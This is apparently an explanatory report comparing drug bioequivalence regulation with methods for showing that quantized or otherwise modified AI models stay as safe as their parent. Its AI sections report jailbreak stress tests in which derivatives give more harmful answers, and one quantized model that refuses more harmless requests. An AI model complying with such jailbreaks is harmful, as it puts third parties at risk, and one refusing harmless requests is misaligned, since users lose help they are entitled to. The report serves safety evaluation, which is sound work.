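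Regulators reason that patients taking a highly variable drug already experience large swings with the original, so a moderate average difference matters less. The copy's observed average must still lie between 80% and 125% of the original's, and the FDA recommends testing at least 24 volunteers. Without scaling, testing a copy of a drug with 50% variation could require about 100 volunteers, even if the copy's true average was 95% of the original's.

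The limits jump oddly at the switch to scaling. Just below a standard deviation of 0.294, they are 80% and 125%, but at 0.294 they widen to 77% and 130%. Copy B is almost exactly at this threshold, and its interval of 78% to 104% would fit inside the wider limits, but those limits could not have applied because its volunteers took the original only once.

#### Margins in patient trials

A company with a new molecule cannot use blood levels to show that its drug works as well as an older one. It may instead run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new drug is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The trial does not have to rule out that the new drug is better.

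Researchers usually base the margin on past trials that compared the old drug with a placebo. Suppose these show that the old drug's cure rate was 20 percentage points higher than the placebo's, with a confidence interval of 12 to 28. The cautious estimate of its benefit is 12 points. If regulators want the new drug to keep at least half of that, the margin is 6 points. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for its shortfall against the old drug lies entirely below 6 points. With a margin above 12, a drug that worked no better than the placebo might pass.

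This assumes that the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. A badly run trial can also make two drugs look alike, for example because many patients in both groups skip doses. So when FDA recommends a patient trial for a generic, it generally wants a placebo group too, and both products have to do better than the placebo.

Generic makers also use non-inferiority tests for features on which a copy may be better than the original but not worse. For example, some opioid tablets are designed to be hard to crush or inject, and a generic version must be no easier to abuse than the original.

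A bioequivalence limit therefore rests on a general judgement about what difference is acceptable, while a non-inferiority margin starts from a measured benefit. Gringras's 2-point margin for safety scores was also a judgement, and is closer to a bioequivalence limit.

### The average can hide some patients

The standard test establishes average bioequivalence, which means that the two products deliver similar amounts of the drug on average across the volunteers, but not necessarily in each person.

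Suppose 22 of 24 volunteers absorb a copy exactly as well as the original, but the other two absorb 40% less. On average, the volunteers absorb about 96% as much from the copy as from the original. If the within-person variation is 15%, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 105%, and the copy passes. If the volunteers are typical, one patient in twelve will absorb 40% less of the drug from the copy than from the original.

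In 2001, FDA described a stricter test, individual bioequivalence, to deal with this. In its main form, the requirement is

[(μT − μR)² + σD² + (σWT² − σWR²)] / σWR² ≤ θ.

The first term is the squared difference between the average logged levels of the copy (T, for test) and the original (R, for reference). The second, σD², measures how much that difference varies from person to person, so it accounts for the two volunteers in the example. The last part of the numerator compares how much the levels from each product vary when the same person takes it repeatedly. Dividing by σWR² expresses the result relative to the original's own variation, and θ is the limit on that result.

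Switching from the original to the copy should not change the level of the drug in a patient's blood much more than taking the original again would. Gao and colleagues applied similar logic to AI models by comparing a host's replies with the natural variation among replies from the reference weights.

Individual bioequivalence requires more of volunteers, who have to take at least one of the products more than once. FDA said in its 2022 draft that regulators do not currently use it. A third method, population bioequivalence, compares the total variation of the two products as well as their averages, and FDA uses it mainly for certain laboratory tests. The check on variability for narrow therapeutic index drugs also goes beyond averages, but it might not reveal a small group of patients who absorb the copy poorly.

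The FDA's ban on deleting extreme results gives some protection. The agency warned in the 2022 draft that an outlier may represent a small part of the population for whom the products are not equivalent. But a study with 24 volunteers may well include nobody from that group.

The same weakness matters more for AI safeguards than for drugs when a parent model and its derivative refuse equally often but fail on different requests. This is because attackers deliberately look for the requests that get through, whereas patients who absorb a copy badly do not do so by choice.

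### Copies of copies

Small differences can add up if each copy is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the first copy delivers 93% as much of a drug as the original, and the second and third each deliver 93% as much as the copy before. The third copy delivers 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.804, or about 80% of the original amount.

With 24 volunteers and 20% variation, a study comparing each copy with the one before it would give an interval of about 84% to 103%, so every copy would pass. A study comparing the last copy with the original would give an interval of about 73% to 89%, so that copy would fail.

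FDA prevents this by choosing a reference standard for each drug, normally the original, and requiring every generic maker to use it in its volunteer studies. If a maker later changes its generic enough to need a new volunteer study, FDA recommends comparing the changed product with the reference standard, not with the maker's previous version.

The protection isn't perfect. If the original is no longer on sale, FDA may choose another product as the standard, so new copies may be compared with an earlier copy instead of the original. Comparing every copy with the original also doesn't guarantee that the copies are equivalent to each other. One with a ratio of 0.90 and another with a ratio of 1.10 could both pass, but a patient who switched from the stronger to the weaker would get about 18% less of the drug.

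Chains of derivatives can be much longer for AI models. If each of 40 generations kept 99% of the previous one's refusals, the last would keep only about 67% of the first model's, so each derivative would have to be compared with the ancestor that had the full safety evaluation.

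## What do drug regulators require when only the formulation changes?

The FDA asks for more testing when a change is more likely to affect how much of the drug reaches the blood, or how quickly. If the maker of an ordinary tablet slightly changes the amount of filler, it only has to note the change in its annual report. A larger change in the amount requires a laboratory test of how the tablet dissolves, and switching to a different filler normally requires a study in people. These rules depend on predictions about which changes matter, and some of those predictions have been wrong.

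### Three levels of change

Drug makers often alter a tablet after approval, for example because a supplier closes or a factory becomes too small. The active ingredient and dose stay the same, but the inactive ingredients, machines or site may change. FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1995), known as SUPAC-IR (short for scale-up and post-approval changes, immediate release), sorts these changes by their likely effect. Changes in the inactive ingredients have three levels:

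| Level | Likely effect on the tablet | Example | Tests beyond routine quality and stability checks | How the maker reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably undetectable | The filler changes by up to 5% of the tablet's weight | None | In the next annual report |
| 2 | Could be significant | The filler changes by 5 to 10% of the tablet's weight | Dissolution in glassware | Application that FDA must approve first |
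| 3 | Probably significant | A new filler replaces the old one | Dissolution and a bioequivalence study in people | Application that FDA must approve first |

The limits depend on what each ingredient does. In a 200 mg tablet, a maker can add 10 mg of filler at Level 1. Magnesium stearate, which stops the powder sticking to the machines, also repels water and can slow dissolution, so Level 1 allows its amount to change by only 0.5 mg, and a change of more than 1 mg is Level 3. If an ingredient does several jobs, the strictest of its limits applies, according to FDA's *SUPAC-IR Questions and Answers about SUPAC-IR Guidance* (1997).

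The level of a change also depends on the drug. A Level 2 change becomes Level 3 if the drug has a narrow therapeutic index, as warfarin and lithium do, or if it neither dissolves well nor passes easily through the gut wall.

For the dissolution test, a laboratory puts at least 12 tablets in warm liquid and measures how much of the drug has dissolved at several times. If the drug dissolves and absorbs well, the new tablet passes when 85% dissolves within 15 minutes in dilute acid. For other drugs, the laboratory compares the old and new tablets, in one liquid or in five of differing acidity. It can summarize the comparison with a similarity factor:

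f₂ = 50 · log₁₀ { 100 / √[1 + (1/n) Σ(Rₜ − Tₜ)²] },

where Rₜ and Tₜ are the percentages of the old and new tablets dissolved at time t, and n is the number of times. Identical tablets score 100. If the two differ by 10 percentage points every time, the score is just under 50, which is the pass mark.

FDA measures each ingredient change against the recipe it approved, not the latest version. Suppose a filler makes up 40% of a tablet and the maker raises it to 44%, which is a Level 1 change. Later raising it to 48% is a Level 2 change, even though the second step is no bigger than the first, because the filler is now 8 points above the approved recipe. This prevents a maker from reaching a very different tablet through small steps that each avoid testing.

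#### Effort does not set the level

If a company moves production to a factory in another city but keeps the same equipment, procedures and conditions, SUPAC-IR asks for a dissolution comparison but no study in people, and the company does not have to wait for FDA's approval. FDA treats a seemingly smaller change, replacing the alcohol used to bind the powders with water, as Level 3 because it may significantly affect how the tablet performs, even though the liquid may not remain in the finished tablet. Swapping one colour for another is also Level 3, although removing a colour is Level 1.

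The European Commission's threshold for modified AI models instead measures the computing power used for the modification. Quantizing a model takes very little computing power, yet some of Kadadekar's builds lost much of their refusal behaviour. The drug regulators' approach would require a substantial test for any change that can have this effect, however little computing it took.

Congress wrote the graded approach into law in 1997. FDA still considers its core principle relevant, but most of the guidances are about thirty years old and may conflict with newer ones. In March 2026, FDA invited comments for 90 days in *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026). It asked which recommendations are still useful, what makes them hard to apply, how to make them clearer, and what new topics to add. It also asked whether companies can readily tell which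 level a change belongs to.

### When a laboratory test can replace a study in people

The FDA can waive a study in people if a laboratory test is expected to predict the result well enough. One common waiver covers other strengths of the same tablet. If a company has shown that its 100 mg tablet is bioequivalent to the original, it may not need to repeat the study for its 50 mg tablet. The two tablets must generally contain the same ingredients in the same proportions, and the 50 mg tablet must pass a dissolution test.

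This assumes that tablets with the same recipe behave alike at different sizes, but they may not. A tablet with twice the material and the same shape has about 21% less surface per milligram, and some slow-release tablets release the drug through their surface.

Another waiver covers tablets that dissolve quickly and contain a highly soluble, highly permeable drug. SUPAC-IR counts a drug as highly soluble if the largest strength dissolves in 250 millilitres of liquid across the range of acidity found in the body. A 400 mg tablet fails if only 1 mg of the drug dissolves in each millilitre, because it would need 400 millilitres. A drug is highly permeable if the body generally absorbs more than 90% of it. A patient who takes a tablet that meets all these conditions has in effect swallowed a solution, so the other ingredients have little chance to affect absorption.

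FDA can also waive the study, under stricter conditions, for some drugs that dissolve well but pass slowly through the gut wall. The tablet has to dissolve very quickly, and its inactive ingredients must closely match the original's, because some inactive ingredients can change how long the drug spends in the part of the gut that absorbs it. Drugs with a narrow therapeutic index don't qualify for either solubility waiver.

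A company can skip a study in people even for a Level 3 change if it has verified that laboratory dissolution tests predict blood levels for that product. Quality scores for quantized models wouldn't meet this condition, because they don't reliably predict refusals.

### A change of filler: phenytoin, 1968

The poisonings from the epilepsy drug phenytoin occurred in Brisbane in 1968, among patients who took one brand. *Are Excipients Inert?* (Amaral Silva, Davies and Löbenberg, 2018) re-examined the case. The calcium sulphate in the old capsules had interacted with the drug and reduced its absorption. When lactose replaced it, much more of the drug reached the blood. Phenytoin is safe and effective only at 10 to 20 micrograms per millilitre of blood, so there was little room for an increase.

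The mistake was to infer that a filler with no medical effect of its own could not alter the dose. The new capsules were arguably better than the old ones, because patients absorbed more of the drug from them. But doctors had presumably set doses using the old capsules, which delivered too little.

Under SUPAC-IR, the same change would now need a study in people, because it replaces an ingredient and because phenytoin is on the list of drugs with a narrow therapeutic range. A dissolution test might not have been enough. When Amaral Silva and colleagues made capsules with each filler and compared them in water, the similarity factor was 52, high enough for the two to count as similar.

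Amaral Silva and colleagues tested only re-created capsules, and their test may have hidden the problem because it used 900 millilitres of water, enough to dissolve both the drug and the calcium salt. In a separate experiment with more concentrated solutions, phenytoin formed a solid when they added calcium.

Changes to phenytoin still cause concern even after the new version passes a bioequivalence study. Medsafe (2019), New Zealand's medicines regulator, described a minor change to Pfizer's capsules, which the company announced in 2018. The new capsules had passed their bioequivalence study, but New Zealand's monitoring centre received three reports of seizures associated with the switch. Three reports can't establish that the new capsules caused the seizures, since people with epilepsy also have seizures when their medicine hasn't changed.

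### From one strength to another: bupropion, 2006 to 2013

Wellbutrin XL is an antidepressant tablet that releases its active ingredient, bupropion, slowly enough for patients to take it once a day. FDA approved five generic versions of the 300 mg tablet without any study of that strength. The companies had compared only their 150 mg tablets with the 150 mg original. The guidance at the time allowed this because higher doses of bupropion carry a risk of seizures and FDA did not expect the two strengths to behave differently in the body.

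One of the five was Budeprion XL, which Impax made and Teva sold. In the first half of 2007, soon after its approval, FDA received 85 reports of problems from patients who had switched to the 300 mg tablet. In 78 of them, the antidepressant effect had faded. More than half of the patients who went back to the original reported improvement.

FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence* (April 2008) concluded that the generic was equivalent, partly because the 150 mg tablet had met the usual limits of 80% and 125%. On an empty stomach, the generic's total exposure was 98% of the original's and its peak was 89%, although the confidence interval for the peak started at 80.3%, just above the lower limit. The generic also peaked after 2 to 3 hours instead of 5 to 6, but the rules set no limit on this and FDA did not consider the difference clinically important.

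FDA also pointed out that depression often returns during treatment. In trials of antidepressants, about 5 to 8% of patients relapsed within four weeks while still taking a drug that had worked for them. If 10,000 people switched tablets in a month, 500 to 800 would relapse even if the two products were identical. FDA wrote that it would be incorrect to attribute these relapses to the switch.

Given the relapse figures, FDA could have received 85 complaints even if nothing was wrong with the tablet. Someone had to test the 300 mg strength to find out, and there was already a reason to do so. According to The Medical Letter's *Budeprion XL 300 Has Been Withdrawn* (2012), an independent laboratory had reported in 2007 that Budeprion XL released more of the drug in the first four hours than the original did. The generic used a matrix to slow the release, while the original used a membrane.

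FDA asked Impax and Teva to study the 300 mg tablet in patients who had complained, but the companies could not recruit enough of them and gave up in late 2011. FDA had already decided in 2010 to sponsor its own study in 24 healthy volunteers, and the results came in August 2012, nearly six years after approval. FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013) reports that the generic did not release the drug at the same rate or to the same extent as the original. The companies stopped shipping it, and FDA formally withdrew approval the following March in *Impax Laboratories, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release Tablets* (2013).

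The extrapolation from the 150 mg tablet to the 300 mg tablet was wrong for two of the five products. FDA at first thought the fault might lie in Impax's formulation, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. But the other four makers had received the same waivers, and when they tested their 300 mg tablets, three passed and Watson's failed.

*Withdrawal of Generic Budeprion for Nonbioequivalence* (Woodcock, Khan and Yu, 2012) announced that FDA would change its recommendations for these tablets. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Generics Research Forges Ahead After Agency’s Bupropion Mea Culpa*, Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug centre, admitted that its conservative approach had not reached the right conclusion in time.

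AI developers could easily make a similar inference from one size to another, because many release the same model in several sizes. A safety test on the 4-bit version of a 3-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the 4-bit version of the 30-billion-parameter model in the same family, even if the same software made both files.

### From the average to the individual: levothyroxine, 2017

Levothyroxine replaces a hormone that the thyroid gland makes. Small differences in dose matter, so doctors use blood tests to adjust the dose for each patient. In March 2017, at the request of the French authorities, Merck introduced a more stable formula of Levothyrox, the main brand in France. Mannitol and citric acid replaced lactose, while the active ingredient stayed the same. More than two million patients had to switch within a few months.

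Merck had tested the new formula in a trial with 204 healthy volunteers, and the 90% confidence interval for total exposure lay within 90 to 111%, the tighter limits that European regulators use for such drugs. Even so, 31,411 patients, or about 1.4% of those taking the new formula, had reported side effects by April 2018.

Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, reanalysed the trial and calculated a ratio for each volunteer. Only 67 of the 204 (32.8%) had a ratio between 0.90 and 1.11. About a fifth absorbed at least 20% less from the new formula, and another fifth absorbed at least 25% more. The researchers argued that average equivalence could not show that each patient could switch safely, and that regulators should have considered individual bioequivalence.

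That is right about what an average can establish, but the 32.8% is much less alarming than it looks. Each volunteer took each formula only once, so the ratios also include variation from one occasion to the next. If a person's absorption of the same tablet varies by 18%, only about 32% of volunteers would have ratios between 0.90 and 1.11 even if the two formulas were identical. This variation could explain the whole spread, or some of the spread could come from real differences in how people respond to the new formula. The trial could not distinguish between these possibilities. Concordet and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was not designed for their question and call the result a warning signal, not proof that patients cannot switch.

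The result also depends on whether the analysis counts the hormone that healthy volunteers make themselves. The 32.8% figure excludes each person's starting level, as the European rules recommend. With that level included, 83.3% of the ratios were within the range. But a healthy thyroid can make less hormone when a tablet supplies more, which reduces the measured differences between tablets. Many patients' thyroids can't adjust this way, so the higher figure may overstate how similar the tablets are for them.

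Mannitol might reduce the absorption of levothyroxine, though the evidence is indirect. Levothyroxine dissolves well but passes slowly through the gut wall, and mannitol can speed material through the intestine, leaving less time for absorption. About 2.3 grams of mannitol reduced the absorption of another drug, cimetidine, by 29%. A Levothyrox tablet contains only about 0.07 grams of mannitol, and nobody knows whether that little has any effect.

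A second paper, *Why Were More Than 200 Subjects Required to Demonstrate the Bioequivalence* (Concordet, Gandia and colleagues, 2019), argued that such a large trial defeated the purpose of the tighter limits. With 18% variation, a trial with 24 volunteers would pass only if the observed average were between about 98% and 102%, whereas one with 204 could pass with anything from 93% to 108%. This objection is weaker, because a larger trial makes it easier to pass only those products whose true average is inside the limits. The risk of passing a product whose true average is outside them stays at about 5%.

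The French medicines agency did not accept that the formulas were inequivalent. *Levothyroxine*, a post on a bioequivalence forum, quotes the agency's finding that thyroid imbalances could occur during the switch but that the new formula caused no new type of side effect. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, quotes the agency's co-director as saying that the individual differences only confirmed that people vary in their sensitivity to the drug. In *Authors’ Reply to Coste et al* (2019), Concordet and colleagues deny having tried to explain the symptoms and say they were criticizing only the use of average bioequivalence to decide whether patients can switch.

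The dispute is therefore about whether average results can be applied to individual patients. Both sides accept that some patients may need a new dose, which is a good reason to check their hormone levels after a switch. According to Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Lévothyrox*, the old formula will remain available as Euthyrox until the end of 2028.

### Changes agreed in advance

A maker that expects to change its product repeatedly can agree with the regulator on some of the tests before making the first change. Drug companies can do this through what FDA calls a postapproval change management protocol. Makers of medical devices that contain AI, such as software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke, can use a similar document called a predetermined change control plan.

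Normally, the maker of an authorized device needs a new submission to FDA before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining the software could easily be such a change. In 2022, Congress allowed FDA to authorize a plan together with the device, so that changes made according to the plan need no new submission. FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalized in December 2024, recommends that a plan include:

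- **A description of the changes:** what the maker intends to alter, in enough detail for someone to verify each change.
- **A protocol:** how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the software, what results it must achieve, and how it will release the update and inform users.
- **An impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol controls those risks.

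Suppose the maker of the stroke software wants to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Its plan might require testing the new version on 500 scans not used in training, and require that it not miss significantly more strokes than the authorized version. The maker can use the plan to release the new version only if it passes, and then keeps the records. Extending the software to detect tumours would be a new use, which the plan could not cover.

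Under the plan, as under the SUPAC levels, FDA considers the likely effect of a change and the evidence the change needs, not the cost of retraining. The law also limits drift. Another company that wants to show its new device is equivalent to this one must compare the new device with the version FDA originally authorized, not a version the maker later changed under the plan.

These plans depend on the maker controlling the updates, running the tests and answering to FDA for the results. A developer could write a similar plan for its own quantized releases of a model, but it could not make other people who download the weights follow it.

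## How could a derivative be shown to be as safe as its parent?

An evaluator can give both models the same prompts and test whether the derivative's rate of harmful answers exceeds its parent's by more than a margin set in advance. This takes a few thousand prompts for common failures and far more for rare ones, and the comparison can't rule out an attack that the evaluator didn't try.

### Equal scores can hide different answers

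The usual evidence that a compressed model is as good as its original is a comparison of their average scores. Singh studied what these averages don't show, using public results from 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a single task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. The median churn, meaning the share of test items that one model got right and the other got wrong, was 12%, or about five times as much. Churn is larger because gains and losses cancel out in the accuracy score. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had the same score as its original, but in 128 of these it still got different items right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 geography questions, a compressed model got 34 questions wrong that its original had answered correctly and 34 right that its original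 had missed, so about a third of the results changed while the score stayed at 42.9%.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as its original, taken from research papers, model cards and software documentation. None of the claims declared a margin in advance. They also lacked item-by-item results for the tasks they covered, so outsiders couldn't repeat the comparisons. Of the 11 claims that gave enough information to check the size of their tests, ten used enough items for a 2-point margin. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

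These were all accuracy tests, mostly multiple-choice or short-answer questions in English. Gains and losses also partly cancel in safety tests. When Kaya had three models continue a compliant reply to a harmful request, quantizing them to 4 bits changed the judge's label on 8.0% to 18.5% of the prompts, but the largest net change was 6.2 percentage points.

Unlike accuracy tests, safety tests seldom have an answer key, so a judge has to label the answers, and the judge's mistakes add to the churn. But harmful answers can be rare, which limits churn. If each model gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts, their labels can differ on at most 2%.

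The direction of a change also matters, because it is worse for a derivative to help where its parent refused than to refuse where its parent helped. Xu and colleagues therefore report the share of the parent's refusals that the derivative turns into compliance. Prompts that the parent never refused can't dilute this figure. But it is above zero for any model whose answers vary from run to run, so it should be reported with the number of changes in the other direction.

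Some safety labels change between runs even when the model does not. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) reran unmodified models on the same harmful requests in a different order. On one model, 36 of 472 labels changed. Across 84 such comparisons, the share of harmful answers moved by as much as 2.75 percentage points, because the serving software groups requests differently each time and its arithmetic is not exactly repeatable. An evaluator who wants to use a 2-point margin should first measure how much the parent's results vary between runs.

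### How many prompts the test needs

Score each prompt +1 if only the derivative gives a harmful answer, −1 if only the parent does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the net change. The squared score is 1 whenever the models disagree and 0 otherwise, so if there is no true difference between the models, the variance of the score equals the churn. This leads to the formula that Singh uses for the number of prompts:

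n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / margin².

The 1.645 limits a derivative exactly at the margin to a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives one that is truly no different from its parent an 80% chance.

Singh's main example compares two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school maths problems. Their scores were only 0.58 points apart, but the churn was 17.66%. With a 2-point margin, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.1766 / 0.02², or about 2,730 problems, nearly three times the number in the test.

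| Churn | Margin | Prompts to show "no worse" | Prompts to show "equivalent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.66% | 2 points | 2,730 | 3,780 |
| 5% | 2 points | 773 | 1,070 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 12,400 | 17,100 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number needed. Singh estimates that an evaluator who treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples would typically need about four times as many.

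The last column corrects an error. Singh says the formula gives a two-sided equivalence test an 80% chance of passing, but this is true only for a one-sided, non-inferiority test. An identical derivative can fail a two-sided test by looking too unsafe or too safe, so the 20% risk of failure has to be split between the two. As Shieh (2016) explains in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, the calculation then needs the value for 10% (1.282) instead of the value for 20% (0.842), which requires about 39% more prompts. With 2,730 prompts, an identical derivative would pass the two-sided test only about 60% of the time.

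The formula also assumes that the models are equally safe. If the derivative is really 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, only 1 point of room is left, so the test needs about four times as many prompts. A derivative close to the limit will usually fail a test of ordinary size, as Copy B did in the drug example.

### Why "no worse" is usually the right question

A derivative shouldn't fail a safety test because it gives fewer harmful answers than its parent, but this can happen with a two-sided test, as Kaya's results for Qwen3-4B show. By Kaya's own labels, the 4-bit version continued into harmful content 4.0 points less often than the original, with a 90% confidence interval from 10.8 points less to 0.3 points more. Kaya's test allowed a difference of up to 5 points in either direction, so the labels did not establish equivalence. But a one-sided test with the same margin would only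 check for an increase, and the 4-bit version would pass because the interval's upper end is 0.3 points.

The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities. If the parent could not guide a novice through making a pathogen, the derivative must be no more capable of doing so, but the derivative should not fail because it has lost some ability in biology.

A model that refuses everything would pass a one-sided test, and so would one that produces gibberish. The evaluator therefore also needs to test whether the derivative still helps with harmless requests, especially those that sound harmful. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks but refused more harmless requests written like them, so it would pass the first test and might fail the second.

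Two-sided tests still make sense when a change in either direction would be a fault. For example, if an evaluator measures how much more favourably a model treats one group than another, a shift towards either group could be a problem.

### Setting the margin

Gringras points out that a 2-point margin means something different when the starting score is 98% than when it is 70%. This matters most for rare harms. If a parent gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and its derivative to 2.9%, the 1.9-point rise is within the margin, so the derivative would pass a large enough test even though it gives harmful answers nearly three times as often.

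Tests of ordinary size have the same problem. Suppose the parent gives 20 harmful answers to 2,000 requests and the derivative gives 40. Even if no request draws a harmful answer from both models, the upper confidence limit for the increase is about 1.6 percentage points, so the derivative passes despite giving twice as many harmful answers.

Setting the margin as a ratio avoids this. If the parent's rate were 1%, drug regulators' upper limit of 125% would allow the derivative a rate of up to 1.25%, a margin of a quarter of a percentage point. With 2% churn, a test of that margin would need about 19,800 prompts.

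*Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) reviews how researchers justify margins for treatments such as surgery and psychotherapy. One common rule, also used for drugs, requires a new treatment to keep at least half of the old treatment's proven benefit. That rule would be far too lenient for refusals. Suppose safety training cut a model's harmful answers from 40% to 2%, and the cautious estimate of the reduction is 35 percentage points. The rule would allow a margin of 17.5 points, so a derivative that gave harmful answers to 19% of requests could pass.

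Another of Axelsson's suggestions applies better to model derivatives. If researchers in a field treat a difference of a certain size as noteworthy when it favours a new treatment, they can't reasonably call the same difference unimportant in an equivalence trial. By that standard, a developer who advertises a 1-point improvement in safety from one release to the next should not dismiss a 1-point loss after quantization.

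The margin should also depend on how bad the failure is. An evaluator might choose something like this:

| Finding to carry over | What the test must rule out | Margin | Assumed churn | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses plainly harmful requests | More harmful answers | 0.5 points | 2% | 4,950 |
| Withstands known jailbreaks | More harmful answers | 2 points | 10% | 1,550 |
| Avoids stereotypes in open-ended answers | More stereotypes | 3 points | 15% | 1,030 |
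| Helps with harmless requests that sound harmful | More refusals | 5 points | 10% | 250 |
| Lacks a catastrophic capability | Crossing the parent's absolute limit | None | – | Set by experts |

The first four tests need about 7,800 prompts in total. A derivative has to pass all four, so if one that is as safe as its parent has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has only about a 41% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance for each test to 95% raises the overall chance to 81% and the total to about 13,600 prompts. The risk of passing a derivative that is unsafe in one respect stays at about 5%, because it still has to pass the test it should fail.

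No percentage margin makes sense for the last row. If evaluators concluded that the parent could not give serious help with a biological weapon, a small rise in the number of successful attempts could overturn that conclusion. The evaluator would need to have experts examine what the derivative can do and apply the original threshold again.

#### When neither model fails

The sample-size formula does not work for very rare failures. If neither model fails on any prompt, the measured churn is zero, and the formula gives a required sample size of zero.

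A model that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 prompts without a failure, so passing all 300 is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. In general, if a model passes every prompt, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives the approximate upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 at that confidence therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

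Small tests can look much more reassuring than they are. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave models the same 100 prompts in English and Somali. Two refusal rates were 100%, but the confidence interval for each extended down to 96%.

### A bridging test

Drug makers use a bridging test to link a changed product to the evidence on the original. A bridging test for a model could work like this:

1. The evaluator records the exact derivative, including its settings and software. The comparison is with the ancestor that had the full safety evaluation, so that small losses can't build up from one generation to the next.
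2. Before running anything, the evaluator declares the prompts, the margins, the scoring method and the number of prompts.
3. The evaluator runs the ancestor twice to measure the background churn. A version with deliberately weakened refusals is also useful, because a test that can't detect the weakening is too insensitive to pass anything.
4. Both models answer the same prompts under the same conditions, and the same judge labels the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
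5. The derivative keeps the ancestor's result for each test in which the upper confidence limit is below the margin. If the limit is above it, the evaluator can run more prompts under a plan agreed in advance, or give the derivative a full evaluation.

The first step has to specify an exact file because rerunning the same compression method can change how the model scores. Singh made 4-bit versions of four models with GPTQ and AWQ, changing only the random sample of calibration text. This changed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons.

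The ancestor and the derivative also need to be scored by the same rule. Singh scored one set of maths answers with two rules from the same testing program. The reported accuracy was 23.2% under one and 56.6% under the other, because the stricter rule rejected answers with a dollar sign before the number. If the ancestor's published score came from one rule and the derivative's from the other, the difference between the scores would be meaningless.

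#### A worked example

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran a test much like this on a way of serving models faster. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. A host can speed the model up by using even fewer, which means changing one line in the settings but not the weights.

Running a model with about two-thirds of its usual number of experts lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than 2 points. But with a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, harmful answers rose significantly in three of nine models, by up to 18.4 points. Most of the loss of safety occurred while the model processed the prompt and started its answer. SafeStart, the proposed repair, therefore uses the full number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer, and fewer after that.

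To check the repair, the researchers fixed the analysis in advance and used 889 harmful requests that had played no part in designing it. They allowed a rise of up to 3 points compared with the original model:

| Model | Rise with fewer experts (points) | Rise with SafeStart (points) | No worse than the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 | 2.6 | Not shown |

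DeepSeek-V2-Lite's observed rise was within the 3-point margin, but 889 requests were too few to rule out a rise above it. The researchers set the margin before this check but after running their first two models, which slightly weakens the advance commitment.

Such a test takes little computing time. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that generating and judging answers to 1,416 requests takes minutes on one graphics card. At that rate, even 13,600 prompts would take hours, although larger models and longer answers would increase the time.

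#### Choosing the prompts

Two models can look equally safe when they are compared only on easy prompts. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of noninferiority tests in medicine, warns that a study may be unable to detect a real difference, a problem known as a lack of assay sensitivity. In the experiment with fewer experts, an evaluator who used only plainly worded requests would have passed the modified Qwen1.5-MoE, because it gave harmful answers to 7.6% of them both before and after the change. With the jailbreak, the rate rose from 46.6% before the change to 65.0% after it.

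The test should also allow long replies. Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies reached that limit. Many of these began like refusals but were cut off around the point where they started to comply. Across the three models, the AI judge and Kaya disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that were cut off, but on only 12.9% of those that finished.

A derivative also needs testing in the languages its users speak. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) put the same 2,693 prompts to four models and found that translating part of a prompt into Spanish shifted refusal rates by 0.5 to 13.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Only the largest shift was clearly more than chance. Because the study compared languages within each model, it shows that an English result can be a poor guide to another language, but not that compression or fine-tuning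 does more damage in some languages than in others. A bridging test can easily compare parent and derivative in each language.

#### Judging the answers

If the judge makes random errors, the evaluator needs more prompts. In Singh's simple model, each safety score contains a judging error with variance v, and the errors for the two models' answers to the same prompt have correlation ρ. Judging then adds 2v(1 − ρ) to the variance of the difference between the two scores. Using the same judge for both models helps if it tends to make the same mistake on both answers, because ρ is then high and the errors largely cancel.

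A judge can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Kaya's judge found harmful content in 21.1% of the prefilled replies from Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 38.3% by Kaya's own labels. If a judge misses more of the harm in one model's answers than in the other's, adding prompts won't fix the comparison.

People can't label every answer, but they can concentrate on the ones that matter most. Kaya labelled every pair of replies where the judge had given the two models different labels, plus 25 random pairs from each group where the labels agreed. The random pairs give an estimate of how often the judge was wrong about both models, but a sample of 25 per group leaves wide uncertainty.

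#### Publishing the results

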